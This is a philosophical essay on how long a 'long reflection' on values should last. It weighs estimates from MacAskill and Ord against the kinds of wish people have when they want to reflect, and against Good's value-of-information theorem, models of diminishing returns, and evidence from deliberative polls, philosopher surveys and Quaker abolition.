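# How long a period of moral reflection do people's present wishes support?

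## What a long reflection is and why its length is in question

The long reflection is a proposed period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity would work out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, described the idea in two interviews in 2018. Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, included it in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on the risks that could destroy humanity or ruin its prospects. *What is existential security* lists the three phases of Ord's plan for humanity: bring the risk of such a disaster down and keep it low, then reflect, then achieve whatever humanity is capable of. Estimates of how long the reflection should last range from centuries to millions of years.

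Settling space is the usual example of a choice worth delaying. MacAskill considered dividing the universe into ten billion equal shares, one for each person alive, and letting the owners trade. By his rough numbers, each share would be about a thousand galaxies. He thought this would turn out pretty well, though perhaps not as well as possible, since if there is a right way to use a galaxy, many owners might not find it. Ord estimates that reaching other galaxies would take millions of years, so an owner who regrets her instructions a century after the ships leave could do very little about it. Her galaxies would then be in value lock-in, meaning that one set of values controls their future and nobody can realistically change it.

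During a long reflection, people would postpone only the irreversible shared decision, and Ord expects life and progress in most areas to continue meanwhile. Enforcing the delay would still be difficult. MichaelA (2020) collected early statements of the idea in *Quotes about the long reflection*, and a reader asked in a comment how anyone could stop a single group from acting early without a totalitarian world government. MichaelA answered that only actions that might prove to be major, irreversible mistakes have to wait, and conceded that probably nobody has a detailed answer to the rest of the question.

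Felix Stocker in 2020 and Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, attacked the plan itself. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection*, the objection is that to make the world safe enough to reflect in, humanity would first have to make large, irreversible decisions about global governance, cognitive enhancement and space, which are the decisions it meant to put off. If so, the plan to secure safety first and reflect second breaks down, but it would do so for a reflection of fifty years as well as for one of a million, so the objection does little to settle the length.

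### The lengths on offer

MacAskill gave two very different figures for the length of a long reflection within a year. In January, in Wiblin and Harris's *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), his figure was tens of thousands of years, and he described maybe ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. The hosts' introduction to the same interview gives "hundreds or thousands of years", so the figure already varied before anyone had argued about it. In September, in Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), he said, "Perhaps it's a period of a million years or something."

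Two more estimates followed in 2019. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and metaethics, put the length at thousands or millions of years. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford suggested "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in its research agenda and asked whether humanity's situation warrants such a period. The agenda also cites a 2018 draft by Greg Lewis, *The not-so-Long Reflection?*, which Lewis had not made public.

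Ord gives the shortest figure, in an endnote to the seventh chapter of *The Precipice*. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's set of notes on the book, reproduces the endnote. Ord says it is unclear how long the period would need to be, but he guesses "centuries (or more)" before major irreversible changes. His model is the Renaissance, an intellectual project spread over several centuries and many fields. He adds that humanity could take even longer to reflect on very long projects, such as settling other galaxies. He doesn't think people must finish reflecting before they act, but they need enough confidence in the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each bold and possibly irreversible step. On this reading, the length of reflection depends on the decision, and settling other galaxies allows the longest.

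All of these estimates are guesses, most of them hedged with words like "perhaps", "maybe" or "my guess". They are also given in calendar years, which are an imprecise measure of how much thinking gets done. Ten billion people debating for 10,000 years would amount to 100 trillion person-years, but better minds or better help might get through the same debate sooner. MacAskill still arrives at a million years, even though he assumes vastly greater intelligence than people have now and would like AI systems to supply arguments while people keep the judgement about right and wrong.

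### Whether there is anything to find

According to Ord, the reflection aims to find the true answer to which future is best, "if truth is applicable to moral questions". If it is not, the aim is the answer on which people would converge under an ideal process of reflection. If even convergence is impossible, the aim is the best available conciliation between the remaining views.

The disagreement is between moral realists and moral anti-realists. Realists believe some moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, cruelty would be wrong even if every person who ever lived approved of it. Anti-realists deny that there are any such truths. They may detest cruelty just as much, but they think nothing outside people's attitudes makes them correct.

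For a moral realist, the length of the reflection is in principle a research question. Humanity should go on until it finds the truth, or until further searching is no longer worth the effort. In practice, there is no clear signal that it is time to stop. Armstrong (2019), in *To first order, moral realism and moral anti-realism are the same thing*, offers a self-described caricature of realism in which people improve their morality by certain criteria, such as consistency and simplicity, and stop when they have met them. Nobody knows beforehand how long this will take, and people may reach conclusions they would once have found monstrous. Realists therefore also care how they reach their conclusions. They would reject even a consistent result if they had reached it by talking to a machine built to argue persuasively for anything. MacAskill adds that well-informed people with vast amounts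 of time ought to converge on a correct view if there is one, and that if they did not, he would be more doubtful that there is any fact of the matter.

For an anti-realist, there is no moral truth whose discovery would mark the end of reflection. She might borrow Ord's second option and aim at whatever an ideal process would converge on. Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written two essays on why anti-realists should bother with ethics, doubts that this is an inquiry in the usual sense. If the right answer is defined as whatever the process ends on, the process could end on maximizing the number of bricks and still be right by definition. Someone has to decide which process counts as ideal and how long to let it run, and an anti-realist can base that decision only on what people want.

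The relevant wants are meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences or values, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes or a voter's wish that her opinions on prisons were better informed. If moral truth does not determine how long the reflection should be, meta-preferences have to, and it is an open question whether they support a reflection of anywhere near a million years. MacAskill, who named that figure, said in the same conversation that he was sympathetic to moral realism. Someone who is not has less reason to adopt his figure.

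### Why an anti-realist would reflect at all

Anti-realists think there is no moral truth, but they generally expect to do more than act on whatever seems reasonable at the time. If they did only that, the wants might turn out to be weak. Armstrong, an anti-realist, gives the example of the political theory of justice, which he has not studied. If he studied it, he would expect to form clearer categories, meet arguments that changed what he values, and organize his half-formed ideas. That looks very much like moral learning, and he explains it by a personal preference for more consistent views.

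Carlsmith thinks a mere preference for consistency is too weak to justify how ethicists treat consistency, as something nobody may trade away. Many people find each of these three claims plausible: it is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to save an expensive suit, it is fine to buy the suit when the money could have saved a child far away, and there is no morally important difference between the two cases. The claims cannot all be true, so a realist has to drop one. An anti-realist who merely likes consistency has to weigh that preference against everything else she cares about, including the children and the suit, and it should usually lose.

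Carlsmith is also unsatisfied with the more hard-headed money pump argument, though he used to like it more. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to get A back, ending up three dollars poorer. But such cycles seem rare in real life, and a person who foresees one can pick an option and stick to it. All three preferences were also real, and giving one up may hurt more than losing the money.

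Carlsmith (2023) gives the reasons he does accept in the second essay, *Seeing more whole*. He names three things that a person can gain from reflection when there is no moral truth to look for. She learns what is possible, since some combinations of principles, like the three about the suit, are impossible to live by. She also learns what she is already doing, which may not match what she thinks she believes. A man may write that all men are created equal, and think he believes it, while owning slaves. Finally, reflection lets her choose what to be.

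Choosing is the hardest of these to define, and Carlsmith says he does not fully understand it. In his example, a woman eating a pork chop is horrified to hear about a dog kept for months in a cramped crate. She then remembers that farmers keep pigs in much the same way, but feels nothing for the pigs. On inspection, her reactions differ because her culture happens to favour dogs. No fact obliges her to change, but she can look again at the pigs, ask what horrified her about the dog's treatment, and decide what sort of person she will turn out to have been. Carlsmith grants that some brute motivation has to come in somewhere. Here it is a meta-preference for living by values one has examined and chosen, while Armstrong's was a meta-preference for values that fit together.

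Carlsmith's discussion leaves open how much reflection these wishes support. He insists that the examined life is one good among others, competing with jogging and practising public speaking, and says only that it is worth a lot to him. The reflection in his cases also fits within an ordinary life. The diner might need an evening or a difficult year, and she goes on living and eating while she thinks. Her example supports pausing before an irreversible choice about the galaxies, since people who have not examined what they stand for are badly placed to spread it across the universe, but it gives no reason to pause for a thousand years instead of ten.

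Armstrong comes closer to an estimate. He says that an anti-realist expects moral learning to be sharply limited, perhaps to a few "iterations" beyond her present morality, whereas a realist expects to end up with something fantastic. When a reader asked why he thought so, he said it was just his impression from talking to people in both camps. That is weak evidence, and an iteration is not a unit of time. One reply to his post suggests that some people expect even less moral learning. J Thomas Moros, also an anti-realist, regards his moral intuitions as an irrational set of preferences, like his tastes in food, that he never has to make consistent. For him, moral learning is mostly discovering that he was wrong about some fact about the world.

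### Affordable, useful, wanted

Much of the disagreement over length comes from confusing how long humanity could sustain a reflection with how long it would be useful and how long people want it to last. MacAskill compares the long reflection to the time a person spends thinking before she commits herself to a career, which helps to distinguish the three. Suppose a graduate has enough savings to think for five years before she needs a job. Thinking is useful to her for only six months, because after that nothing she reads or hears changes her mind. She might want to start work after three months, or she might want to think for two years because she enjoys it and does not mind that it no longer affects her decision.

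The longest proposals are based mainly on how long humanity could delay without losing much. MacAskill argues that even a very long delay is a tiny share of the future, and Ord makes a similar point when he writes that people "could stand to" spend longer on the galaxies. Armstrong's few iterations are an estimate of how much reflection would be useful. None of the proposed lengths is based on evidence about how much reflection people want.

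If there is a moral truth to discover, as realists believe, people's wish to stop reflecting early has little authority over how long the reflection should last. For an anti-realist, people's wishes set the length. The benefits of reflection and the sacrifices it requires then matter because people care about them. Most people who want to reflect longer want to do so for what it will bring, and only if they don't have to give up too much.

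So the work has to start with people's wishes, because someone who wants to avoid a terrible mistake is asking for something different from someone who wants to keep growing. The next step is to estimate how much further reflection would improve people's decisions by their own standards, and then how much is lost with each year of waiting. Impatience has to be estimated after these losses, because people may dislike delay only for what it destroys. Any dislike that remains once the losses are counted is a preference for having things sooner. These estimates can then be used to calculate a length. The calculation assumes that the wish can at some point be satisfied, so a wish for endless growth needs separate treatment. The resulting length applies to one person, or to people who want the same thing. What to do with the galaxies is a shared decision, so people who want different lengths still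 need a rule for settling on one.

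## What people might be wishing for when they wish to reflect

Someone who says she wants to think more about her values has expressed a meta-preference, but we can't yet infer a number of years from it. What she hopes to get from reflecting determines the stopping rule, the rule for when to end reflection and make the decision. It also shows whether she wants a waiting period, during which people would postpone irreversible shared decisions. Many people who want to reflect could do so while those decisions go ahead.

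### Five wishes and where they stop

The simplest wish is for a settled answer. A person with this wish wants to know what she values so that she can act on it. She can stop reflecting once she finds out, though that may never happen. Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* discusses how people might search for their idealized values, meaning what they would value after an ideal process of learning and reflection. A conservative reflector guards the convictions she already has, while an open-minded one stays neutral and keeps learning. Gloor worries that very open-minded reflection may not end, because a person has to bring some convictions of her own before she can reach a conclusion. Her idealized values may also be under-defined, so that she could go through the same process twice and come out with different values. A rule to stop when she has the answer is therefore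 incomplete. She also has to decide when to start forming convictions, and Gloor thinks there is no correct time to do so.

The wish to avoid mistakes is easier to satisfy, because it doesn't require certainty. She can stop once she expects further corrections to be worth less to her than the delay. Gloor proposes much the same test for everyday life, that reflection is worth the time as long as the clarity it brings is worth more than the best alternative use of that time. If corrections become rarer and delay continues to have drawbacks, she will eventually reach the point where she can stop, even if she is still unsure about a great deal.

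Someone who wants to keep growing will not reach a point where her wish is fulfilled, because however wise she becomes, she will want to go on learning and changing.

Other people mainly want to remain free to change course. MacAskill compares a society's values to molten glass, and Stein, reviewing his 2022 book in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, takes him to be advising people to keep the glass fluid for later generations, who may disagree with them and will probably know more. This is a wish for a lasting right to revise decisions, and it doesn't imply any particular period of reflection. A couple may want the right to divorce for as long as they are married, but that gives them no reason to delay the wedding by ten years. In the case of the galaxies, a person with this wish would want settlers who can rewrite their own instructions, and waiting a thousand years would not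 satisfy her if the decision were still irreversible.

Finally, some people want to work things out themselves. Carlsmith's wish to live by values he has examined and chosen seems to be of this kind, since he also describes it as "looking out of your own eyes". Such a person would gain little if a perfectly reliable adviser handed her a list of her idealized values. If a machine could settle the question in an afternoon, people who only wanted the answer could stop waiting, but she would still need as long as a human mind takes to work it out.

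### Activities that finish and activities that don't

Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, divides activities into telic and atelic. A telic activity, such as walking home, proving a theorem or buying a house, aims at an end point and is finished when that point is reached. An atelic activity, such as going for a walk or spending time with friends, has no such end point, so people can stop doing it but can't complete it. Setiya counts studying philosophy as atelic, although writing a philosophy essay is telic.

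A person who wants a settled answer, or wants to avoid a mistake, wants telic reflection, which aims at a result and is no longer needed once she has it. A person who wants to keep growing usually wants something atelic. According to Setiya, someone out for a walk already has what she wants from walking, and the same would be true of someone who wants to be growing. She can fulfill that wish today and again next year, whatever anyone decides about the galaxies in the meantime. Whether she could still have a reason to postpone that decision forever is a separate question.

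A telic activity can still go on forever. Setiya classes squaring the circle as telic because it aims at completion, even though nobody can complete it. If a person's idealized values are under-defined, her search for the one settled answer may also be impossible to complete, and she could spend a million years on it while wanting only to finish.

Growth is also harder to classify than walking. Setiya follows a reading of Aristotle on which learning is incomplete by nature, since someone who is still learning a thing has not yet learned it. A person might therefore want growth as a series of completions, such as learning a language, then the violin, then the mathematics she gave up at school. Setiya describes a scientist who lives like this, solving one problem after another until her life begins to feel like endless striving. He advises her to solve problems in order to be at work, instead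 of working only to get them solved. A person who wants completions always has a reason to want more years, while one who took Setiya's advice might enjoy more years but would not need them to have what she wants.

### People who half know what they want, and people who already know

The wishes discussed so far belong to people who can say what they want. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book on aspiration, Callard (2018) describes people who can't. Aspiration, in her sense, is the work of acquiring a value that one only partly grasps. A newcomer to classical music may have an inkling of its value to her, but much of that value lies in distinctions she can't yet hear. By contrast, someone who joins a gym to be healthier already appreciates what exercise is for, and a patient knows she wants a cure and can leave the medicine to her doctor. The aspirant can't be sure she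 wants the value until she has acquired it, and she can't leave the learning to a mentor. She can rely on one for help, but less and less as she learns.

An aspirant may be unable to say when she will have reflected enough, but it would be a mistake to treat this as a wish for endless reflection. She needs time to make progress, and then someone should ask her again. This doesn't mean she needs a waiting period, because much of her learning consists of doing an imperfect version of what she aspires to do, as when a newcomer to music goes to concerts. Callard also denies that approving of a value is enough to acquire it. A woman may conclude that her feminism commits her to political activism and remain as indifferent to activism as before. A century set aside purely for thinking might not change that.

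Callard's account is a problem for anyone who wants to base the length of reflection on present wishes. On her view, the present self's authority derives from the later self's, so the newcomer's present opinion about how long to spend on music would count for little. An anti-realist can reply that the newcomer's inkling is itself a present wish, and is her only reason to defer to the later self. The present wish may also be clearer than Callard allows. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of her book, objects that her aspirants feel only intellectual respect for their pursuits and have no desire to engage in them. A student who enjoys music and wants more of it could probably say a lot about how much time she wants to give it.

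Some people already know what they want. *The Life-Goals Framework* defines a life goal as an objective that someone wants for its own sake and pursues with an "optimizing mindset". Someone with a life goal guards it against change, pursues it in every part of her life, and looks for better ways to achieve it. A doctor who cares deeply about saving lives on her ward, but never considers how to save lives outside it, has only what Gloor calls a life plan.

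A life goal can be directly specified, as when an activist wants to reduce animal suffering. She may welcome more thought about how to reduce it. But if reflection replaced the goal with another, she would have failed by her present standards, so she has no reason to want a waiting period in which to reconsider it. A life goal can also be indirectly specified, as when someone wants to act on whatever she would conclude after thinking at length in ideal conditions. A person with this goal supports as much reflection as the process takes, but she has still fixed the process. Gloor argues that refusing to fix even that much would leave her aims under-defined rather than keep more options open. For the same reason, a wish to remain free to change course can't extend to everything.

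Gloor also separates goals about outcomes from goals about how one lives. Someone who wants as many happy days as possible might treat the next few decades as a mere means to living far longer, so she could accept a very long delay. Someone whose goal is to be a good parent judges herself day by day, and her children would grow up during a long period of reflection.

People who write about reflection are often unsure of their values and eager to examine them, and they may overestimate how common this is. *Reminder*, an essay on why morality is still unsolved, describes how researchers trying to make AI systems act on human values (AI alignment) tend to picture the person whose values the AI should share as someone like themselves.

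### Wishes with conditions attached

Wanting to reflect does not commit a person to accepting whatever she concludes. Alexander (2022), in *Book Review*, responds to MacAskill's treatment of the Repugnant Conclusion, an argument that starts with five billion people at happiness 100, on a scale where 0 means not caring whether one lives or dies. Adding another five billion at happiness 80 seems an improvement because it harms nobody. Redistributing happiness so that all ten billion are at 95 then seems better still, because the average rises from 90 and everyone is equal. Repeating such steps leads to a trillion people at happiness 0.01, in a world supposedly better than the first.

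MacAskill accepts this, and he was one of 29 philosophers who signed a statement that implying the conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Alexander doesn't accept it. He offers principles that would block the argument, such as that creating people whose lives are good but below average is neutral or slightly bad. If somebody proved that these principles also led to a horrible conclusion, he would switch to other axioms. If every set of axioms led to one, he would refuse the first step and keep the original five billion. He grants that this looks "anti-intellectual".

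Carlsmith's point that some combinations of principles are impossible to live by applies here too. Nobody can approve of every step, reject the final world, and avoid circular preferences. This is a good objection to someone who thinks she can do all three. It has less force against Alexander, who openly accepts that he would turn down a first step that looks like an improvement.

Alexander's condition affects how much reflection his wish supports. If a thousand years of careful work established that everyone should move to the trillion-person world, he still wouldn't move, so those years would be of little use to him except as a warning. The condition could also lengthen his reflection, since it might take a long time to find axioms that never lead to anything he considers unacceptable, though he is prepared to give up that search too.

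Other conditions concern the process of reflection. Gloor lists ways a long reflection could distort its own result. Years alone might make a person lonely and bored, while companions would influence her through sympathy or her wish to impress them. She might enhance her mind and then wonder whether to trust the person she had become. If her surroundings were strange enough, she might break down, or settle on some set of values just to finish. Someone could reasonably want to reflect only for as long as she trusts her judgement. If she expects to lose that trust after five years, her wish supports five years of reflection, even if she would still have more to learn.

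### Thinking time, calendar time and other people's time

A person who thinks about her values for two hours a week needs about ten years to put in a thousand hours. Full time, at forty hours a week, she would need 25 weeks. She would learn about as much on either schedule, because learning depends mostly on the hours spent thinking, but she would lose less by putting off a decision for 25 weeks than for ten years.

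Gloor imagines an extreme case in which a person reflects in a comfortable retreat while the outside world is paused. She has a superintelligent AI adviser and simulated copies of herself that can try out other lives and write up what they learned. She could think for decades without delaying anything. But he warns that the pause would change her thinking. Nobody in the retreat needs rescuing from poverty, so a person who might have devoted her life to an urgent cause outside could lose the feeling that made it matter to her. Some of what people want to learn also takes calendar time. For example, a parent of toddlers can't find out what she thinks about raising teenagers just by thinking harder.

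A society can think in parallel, which makes the difference even larger. If ten billion people each think for one hour, together they do more than a million years of continuous thinking in that hour. A million years of thinking can therefore take far less than a million years, though this doesn't show that an hour would be enough, because most of the thinking would be repetition.

How much other people's thinking helps depends on the wish. A person who wants to avoid a mistake can let others look for it, and she may be happy to accept their settled answer if it fits her own values. Gloor argues that it might not, because two people who follow the same procedure for working out what it means to do good impartially have to make judgement calls, and they may reach different answers if their intuitions differ. A person who wants to grow, or to work things out herself, has to do the thinking personally.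 Children born during a long reflection would also have to start from the beginning, so if the decision had to wait until everyone had done this, it would wait for as long as people kept having children.

### A worked example

Suppose a 40-year-old woman says, "I want to think harder about what matters." She has inherited her parents' farm, and a developer has offered to buy it and build houses on it, which nobody could realistically undo. Gloor thinks people choose their life goals much as they choose between a weekend of skiing and a weekend at home, by picturing each option and reframing it until one feels right. So it makes sense to ask the woman about situations she can picture rather than about reflection in general.

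A friend could first ask her, "If someone you trusted completely told you the right answer tomorrow, would you stop thinking about it?" If she says yes, she wants a result. The friend can then ask whether she would sell while still unsure if more thinking was unlikely to change her decision. If she would, she wants to avoid a mistake. If she would wait until she was certain, she wants a settled answer.

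If someone who wishes to reflect would go on thinking even after hearing the right answer, a friend should ask her whether she would be finished once she had worked it out for herself. If she says yes, she wanted to work out the answer herself, and if she says she never wants to be finished, she wants to keep growing.

People can wish to stay free to change course while also having any of the other wishes, so this wish needs a separate question: "If you knew you would never want the farm back, would it still bother you that you couldn't have it back?" Someone who only fears making a mistake has no reason to be bothered.

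| What she wants | How long the sale should wait |
|---|---|
| A settled answer | Until she has one, or until a deadline she sets in case none comes |
| To avoid a mistake | One month, on the figures below |
| To keep growing | No time at all, since she can grow for the rest of her life after selling |
| To remain free to change course | No period would help, so she should lease the land instead of selling it |
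| To work it out herself | About three years in her spare time, or two months on full-time leave |

The figures are invented to illustrate the rules. Suppose each month of delay costs her $2,000, and selling by mistake would be as bad for her as losing $50,000. If she thinks the next month of reflection has a 1 in 20 chance of saving her from that mistake, it is worth $2,500 and she should wait. If the chance falls to 1 in 50 the month after, that month is worth only $1,000 and she should decide. The estimate for working it out herself assumes 300 hours of reading, thinking and talking, at either two or forty hours a week.

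Her friend should also ask what she would do if, after reflecting, she concluded that she ought to give the farm to strangers. If she would refuse, her wish is conditional, like Alexander's, and she has little reason to spend months on arguments that could only lead to that conclusion.

In the example, no period with a number attached is longer than three years, and even the growing can't go on for much more than forty, the most that Setiya says someone at midlife can hope for. The periods might be this short because of her lifespan, so we should ask what she would say if she expected to live for ten thousand years. If she only wants to avoid a mistake about the farm, she might still decide after a month, but if she wants a settled answer about what matters, she might take centuries. She should then answer all the questions again with the galaxies in place of the farm, since a mistake about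 them would bind everyone else as well.

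## How quickly further reflection stops changing people's minds

The woman with the farm could decide after a month because, on the invented odds, more thinking soon became unlikely to save her from a mistake. The real odds of more thinking preventing a mistake could fall much faster or much more slowly. She needs to estimate her returns to deliberation, meaning how much one more unit of reflection would improve her decision by her own standards. If the returns stay high for centuries, even a plain wish to avoid mistakes could support a very long wait. Researchers have mostly measured whether people's opinions change, which is easier to measure, but opinions can change without improving.

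### When free information can't hurt

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose keeping the farm counts as zero. Selling it is worth $30,000 to the owner if she turns out not to miss it, and is as bad as losing $50,000 if she does. She thinks there is a 30% chance she will miss it. The expected value of selling is 0.7 × $30,000 − 0.3 × $50,000 = $6,000, so if she had to decide today she would sell.

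Now suppose she can first spend a free week in a flat in town, and that the week has an 80% chance of leading her to the right choice. She will sell the farm if the week goes well and keep it if it goes badly. There is a 56% chance that it goes well and she is right to sell, and a 6% chance that it goes well but she is wrong to sell. Her expected value is now 0.56 × $30,000 − 0.06 × $50,000 = $13,800, so the week is worth $7,800 to her. If the week had only a 55% chance of leading her to the right choice, she would sell however it went, and it would be worth $0 to her.

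The general proof follows the same reasoning. Whatever she learns, she can still do what she would have done without it. If she always did, her average result over all the possible findings would be the same $6,000. She does something else only when a finding makes another option look better, so learning can't reduce the average. In symbols, with *e* for the possible findings and *a* for the available acts:

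Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* given *e*) ≥ max EU(*a*)

On the left she learns first and then picks the best act for each finding, and on the right she picks one act now.

The proof needs several assumptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" without them. Collecting the information must take no money, time or effort, and must not change how well the options turn out. The owner has to judge the results by the same values before and after she learns it. She also has to trust that when she learns something, she will move to the probabilities she already thinks it would justify.

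Moral reflection usually has the drawback of delaying decisions. It can also change the values by which a person judges the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a week of reflection would convince the owner that she ought to give the farm to strangers, which by her present values is as bad as losing $200,000. Her expected value with the week is 0.9 × $13,800 − 0.1 × $200,000, or about −$7,600. By her present standards, she should sell today rather than spend the week reflecting, even though the week costs her nothing. Alexander has a similar reason to avoid arguments that could lead him to the trillion-person world.

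Good's theorem can still apply if the owner's goal is to act on whatever she would conclude after ideal reflection. Her idealized values are then an unknown fact, like whether she will miss the farm, and reflection gives her information about it. But this only works if there is such a fact, and Gloor suspects that many people's idealized values are under-defined. Bradley and Steele also show, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, that the theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, at least on the plausible theories of how such people should choose. Someone with no exact rate at which she would trade her family's history for money has imprecise desires in this sense, as do most people who are unsure what they value.

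*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 2022) weakens the assumption about trust a little by extending the theorem to evidence that leaves a person uncertain, such as a glimpse in bad light. The person still has to believe that her opinions will change in response to the evidence and not because of, say, the order in which she hears the arguments.

Good's theorem is also about learning new facts, whereas much of moral reflection is thinking harder about facts one already has. Standard decision theory describes an ideal person who already sees everything that follows from her beliefs, so she would gain nothing from a year of thinking without new facts. Real people do benefit from such thinking, but the theorem doesn't measure how much.

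### Two ways for returns to shrink

The benefits of reflection may approach a ceiling, because there is only so much to find. Or they may grow logarithmically, so that each equal gain takes a constant multiple of the previous effort. The table compares the two possibilities in invented units. On the ceiling curve, the maximum gain is 100 units, and every ten years of reflection closes half of the remaining gap. On the logarithmic curve, the first year brings 10 units, and each doubling of the total time brings another 10.

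| Years of reflection | Total gain with a ceiling | Total gain with logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 43 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 143 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 209 |

After ten years, the totals on the two curves are so close that a noisy study couldn't distinguish them. Continuing from a hundred years to a million adds 0.1 units on the ceiling curve and 133 on the logarithmic one. But even with logarithmic growth, each additional year soon adds very little. The tenth year adds about 1.5 units and the thousandth about 0.014, so when to stop depends on how much is lost by waiting another year.

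When people search by trying many candidates and keeping the best, the quality of the best one often grows roughly logarithmically with the number tried. Suppose a philosopher invents moral principles whose quality follows a bell curve, and she can always recognize the best one. On average, the best of 10 will be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 above it, and the best of a million will be 4.9 above it. Going from 1,000 principles to a million takes a thousand times as much work, but increases the best one's distance above the mean by only about half. Planning ahead has a similar problem. With three options at every step, a ten-step plan has 59,049 versions, and an eleventh step triples that. Good judgement about which options to ignore lets a planner look further ahead, but each additional step still multiplies the work.

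A ceiling is more likely if she starts with the most promising questions and the rest are much less promising. If each question is worth half as much as the one before, all the later questions together are worth no more than the first, however many there are.

Returns to reflection can also be much better than logarithmic if a few ideas are far better than the rest and people can recognize them. With some distributions of quality, having a hundred times as many ideas makes the best one ten times as good. Moral ideas might be like this, but people don't always recognize the best ones. New observations can help too. Someone making a practical decision might come up with a weak plan in a second, a reasonable one in five minutes and a better one in a day. After a year of full-time thinking, she would usually learn more by trying something than by thinking further.

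### From minutes to generations

The shortest experiments on reflection last a few minutes. In *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024), researchers asked 100 online workers for their views on a four-day working week and gave each between one and five minutes to write. The average number of different arguments rose from 1.85 with one minute to 2.40 with two and 3.30 with three, then levelled off at 3.39 with four and 3.35 with five. A logarithmic curve fitted these results better than a straight line.

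But a logarithmic curve never levels off, and these averages did after about three minutes. The experiment had around 20 people in each group, and its times covered little more than two doublings, so it can't distinguish slow growth from a ceiling. The researchers then tried four ways of getting another 72 people to take longer, and the number of arguments didn't differ significantly between the four. Both experiments counted arguments, but someone can think of a third argument for a four-day week without changing her mind. The participants also disagreed about how long they wanted. Of those who had five minutes, 60% found it at least a little long and 30% a little short.

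Deliberative polls measure people's opinions before and after a few days of discussion. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together to talk with each other and with experts, and then survey them again. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed up one such poll, America in One Room. It brought 523 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, while a control group of 844 only answered the surveys. Republicans and Democrats ended the weekend closer together on 20 of the 26 most polarized proposals. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), Republican support for taking fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 83% to 59%. The control group hardly changed.

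Ten months later, participants' views on these proposals had mostly moved back towards where they started, and there was no clear long-term effect compared with the control group. But a year after the weekend, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a lasting increase in political engagement.

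Neither curve in the table allows for gains that fade. Fishkin and colleagues don't think the return to old views undermines the poll, because its purpose is to find out what people think when the issues are fresh and they have properly considered the competing arguments. If so, it is better to ask them on Sunday afternoon than the following July. A longer waiting period doesn't necessarily mean more reflection, because people can spend most of a year forgetting what they learned in a weekend.

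Professional philosophers keep thinking for much longer. Some answered the same 30 questions in the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020. Within that group, support for most answers changed by less than two percentage points. The largest shift was 5.9 points towards letting a runaway trolley kill five people rather than diverting it to kill one. Four of the ten largest shifts were on questions about ethics, including a move towards virtue ethics, which focuses on character, and away from consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

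These figures may make philosophers look more settled than they are. PhilPeople, which publishes the results, defines a "swing" as the change in an answer's share relative to the average share of all the answers to the same question. If 15 philosophers out of 100 gave up consequentialism and another 15 took it up, the swing would be zero, even though 30 people had changed their minds. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) raises a similar concern about group discussions, which can rearrange opinions in ways that the usual measures of polarization may miss.

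Philosophers' judgements also seem to depend on things that shouldn't matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave moral puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one puzzle, you can save five people by pushing a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar, and in another, by switching the boxcar to a track where it will kill one person. 24% of respondents rated the two acts as equally good or bad when the switch came first, compared with 45% when the push came first. The order affected the philosophers, including those who said they were experts on these puzzles, about as much as it affected everyone else.

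Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of the participants to reflect carefully and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long and were less likely to treat the two acts as equivalent, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. The delay was very short, and a year of reflection might have reduced this effect. In an earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the order also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. The later study didn't reproduce that result, but according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, other researchers have since confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgements about cases.

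The best evidence of how views change over generations comes from history, and the usual example is the abolition of slavery. In 1688 four settlers at the Quaker meeting in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a petition against slavery. They appealed to the rule of treating others as you would like to be treated, which the other Quakers already accepted. The Yearly Meeting, which had authority over Quakers in the region, declined to act. Seventy years later, in 1758, it began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 it decided to expel those who refused to free their slaves.

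By the Quakers' own standards this was an improvement, and the central argument for it had been available for 88 years. Much of that time went into getting people to take the argument seriously. Slaveholders had an interest in ignoring it, and enslaved people, who knew the most about slavery, had no say in the Meeting. John Woolman, a Quaker tailor, spent years travelling to talk to slaveholders in their homes, while older members died and younger ones took their places. The case shows that improvements can still be available when people haven't changed their minds for decades. It can't show how often long-settled opinions turn out to be wrong, because people remember it for how it ended.

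### Settled opinions and finished reflection

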